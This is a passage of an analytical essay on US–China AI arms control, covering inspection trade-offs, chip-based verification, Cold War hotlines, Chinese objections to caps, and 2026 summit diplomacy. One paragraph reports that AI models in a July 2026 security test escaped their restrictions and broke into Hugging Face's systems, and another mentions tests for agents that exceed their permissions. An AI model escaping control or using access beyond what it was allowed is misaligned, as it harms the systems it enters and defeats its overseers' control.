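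### Better monitoring, better spying

Daley thinks even this modest arrangement could fail, because solving one verification problem can worsen another. Inspectors would use AI to search the records for signs of a hidden training run, but they might also learn how a company trains its models or what the armed forces want them for. As AI improves, they would learn more. The host would then restrict access to protect its secrets, which would leave more doubt about its compliance, and domestic opponents of the treaty would use that doubt to demand stricter inspection.

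Simple numbers show when this would prevent an agreement. Suppose, purely for illustration, that inspectors need 40 hours of computer records a month to be confident of catching a violation, and that the host can release 60 hours before it gives away anything important. Any figure from 40 to 60 would suit both sides. Better analysis then changes the two limits:

| What inspectors learn from each hour | Hours they need | Hours the host can release | Agreement possible? |
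| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As now | 40 | 60 | Yes |
| Twice as much about violations and secrets | 20 | 30 | Yes |
| Twice as much about violations, four times as much about secrets | 20 | 15 | No |

Daley is therefore right that better monitoring can narrow the range of deals states would accept. But this happens only if analysts' ability to extract secrets improves faster than their ability to spot violations, and nobody has measured which is improving faster.

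Engineers can also try to separate the two kinds of information. START I inspectors counted warheads that were covered to hide their design. Daley mentions an equivalent for AI, chips that could use cryptography to confirm how their owner had used them without revealing details of the training. Such chips would help only if both the American and Chinese governments trusted them. Most advanced AI chips are American designs, so Chinese officials would have good reason to suspect that the chips did more than they were supposed to.

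### Warning each other first

The United States and China have started with something much smaller than a treaty. In September 2026, when Xi Jinping visited the White House, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting serious incidents to each other. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) points out that the agreement limits nothing and has no verification or enforcement. Lonergan classes it as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals less secretive and helps them communicate, so that an accident is less likely to start a conflict.

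The two superpowers took many such steps during the Cold War. In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, they agreed on a hotline between Washington and Moscow. During the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, President Johnson used it to tell Soviet leaders that American aircraft in the eastern Mediterranean were going to investigate an attack on an American ship, not to join the war. In 1971 each government promised to warn the other of any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. A year later they agreed to stop their ships and aircraft from making mock attacks on each other at sea. Dangerous encounters became less common but did not end, and in 1988 Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea.

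These measures reduced the risk of misunderstanding without reducing arsenals, which continued to grow through the 1970s.

Some confidence-building measures came before stricter ones. At Stockholm in 1986, 35 states agreed to announce large military exercises and admit inspectors to check on them. American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk in August 1987, a few months before Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty, which required much more thorough inspections. The Stockholm agreement may have made the INF Treaty easier to reach, but Gorbachev wanted both, so his support may explain both.

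An AI channel would be most useful after an accident. In July 2026, during a security test at the American company OpenAI, its models escaped their restrictions and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. If similar models broke into a Chinese network, a quick explanation from Washington might keep Beijing from treating the intrusion as a deliberate attack.

The channel would be least reliable when an accident exposed something secret. Soviet officials lied about the anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk because the truth would have drawn attention to their germ weapons. A government that lost control of a secret military AI would also be tempted to say nothing. The channel would not slow a race either, and governments could point to it when critics asked why they had not agreed on limits.

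### Would a cap freeze the American lead?

Some Chinese commentators suspect that limits on AI would mainly benefit the country that is already ahead. In October 2026 Robert Rubin, a former US treasury secretary, gave a speech in Shanghai urging the United States and China to learn from Cold War arms control. The director of a cyberspace institute at Fudan University replied in the Global Times, a Chinese Communist Party newspaper. The director took the comparison seriously but warned that Washington could use the language of arms control to "entrench existing technological disparities" in international rules. The director does not speak for the government, but the paper seldom publishes views that the government dislikes.

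The Fudan scholar still calls for constraints that bind both countries equally, and suggests starting with incident reports and tests for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) that exceed their permissions.

Japanese naval officers made a similar complaint about the 5:5:3 ratio in the Washington Treaty. The usual reply was that Japan would do even worse in an unrestricted race. That argument might persuade China if it expects to fall further behind, but if it expects to catch up, China would lose more from a freeze than Japan did.

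Unlike the naval ratio, a cap on the compute in each training run would be the same for every country, like the "common upper limit" that Japan later demanded without success. American companies would have to stop at the ceiling while Chinese companies caught up. But the United States would keep other advantages, such as models that its companies had already trained and a larger stock of advanced chips, which would let it run more copies of a permitted model. Limits on chip production would be much closer to the 5:5:3 ratio, because they would preserve the inequality in chip stocks.

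American export controls make the Chinese suspicion more believable. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in data centres abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Four days later Trump said that he wanted China to have only "older chips" and would not mind if it had none, though he admitted that China could make its own (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). The naval treaties had no counterpart to these controls, since the Washington Treaty did not cut Japan off from steel.

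Cui Fan, a Chinese professor of international trade, thinks Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its advantage. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), which quotes him, also calls nuclear talks among China, Russia and the United States neither fair nor realistic while China's arsenal is so much smaller. If Beijing applied the same reasoning to AI, it would refuse a cap until it had caught up.

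A cap might be in China's interest and still fail there, much as resentment of the naval ratio outweighed its benefits in Japan. Equal ceilings would avoid the open insult of a lower limit, but Chinese nationalists could still point to everything the ceilings left out.

### Where Washington and Beijing stand

American and Chinese officials discussed AI at a trade meeting in New York in September 2026, a few days before Xi's visit. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive". Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, observed that Trump was publicly rejecting such guardrails at the time.

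After the summit, each government published its own version of the agreement. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and said the next exchange would take place by November. The Chinese version called them the "AI Dialogue" and said the exchange would take place "in November", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on crisis communications between their militaries.

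It is unclear whether the November exchange took place as a separate meeting. On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the presidents' next summit, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Trump and Xi did discuss AI there on 19 November, but by early December neither government appeared to have announced a separate session of officials, and neither had explained the incident channel in any detail. Two days before the summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not reveal who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

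Bessent said the Shenzhen summit produced one new understanding, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. President Biden and Xi had agreed in 2024 on human control over the use of nuclear weapons, and the new understanding would extend that principle to other military action. But no written statement from the summit included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The promise would be very hard to check, because an outsider could not tell an officer who weighed an AI system's advice from one who approved everything it proposed.

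Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence. His position seemed to soften in Shenzhen. He told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted regulations (Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*), and on 20 November he announced that they would set up "joint guardrails". He gave no details or date. Bessent said the same day that the two countries would continue to compete and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

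The American government has made more definite plans with its own companies. Six of them signed a voluntary accord in September, and on 3 December they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year to monitor their models' safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditors will have no duty to report to China. Trump and Xi were due to meet again later in December at the G20 summit in Miami.
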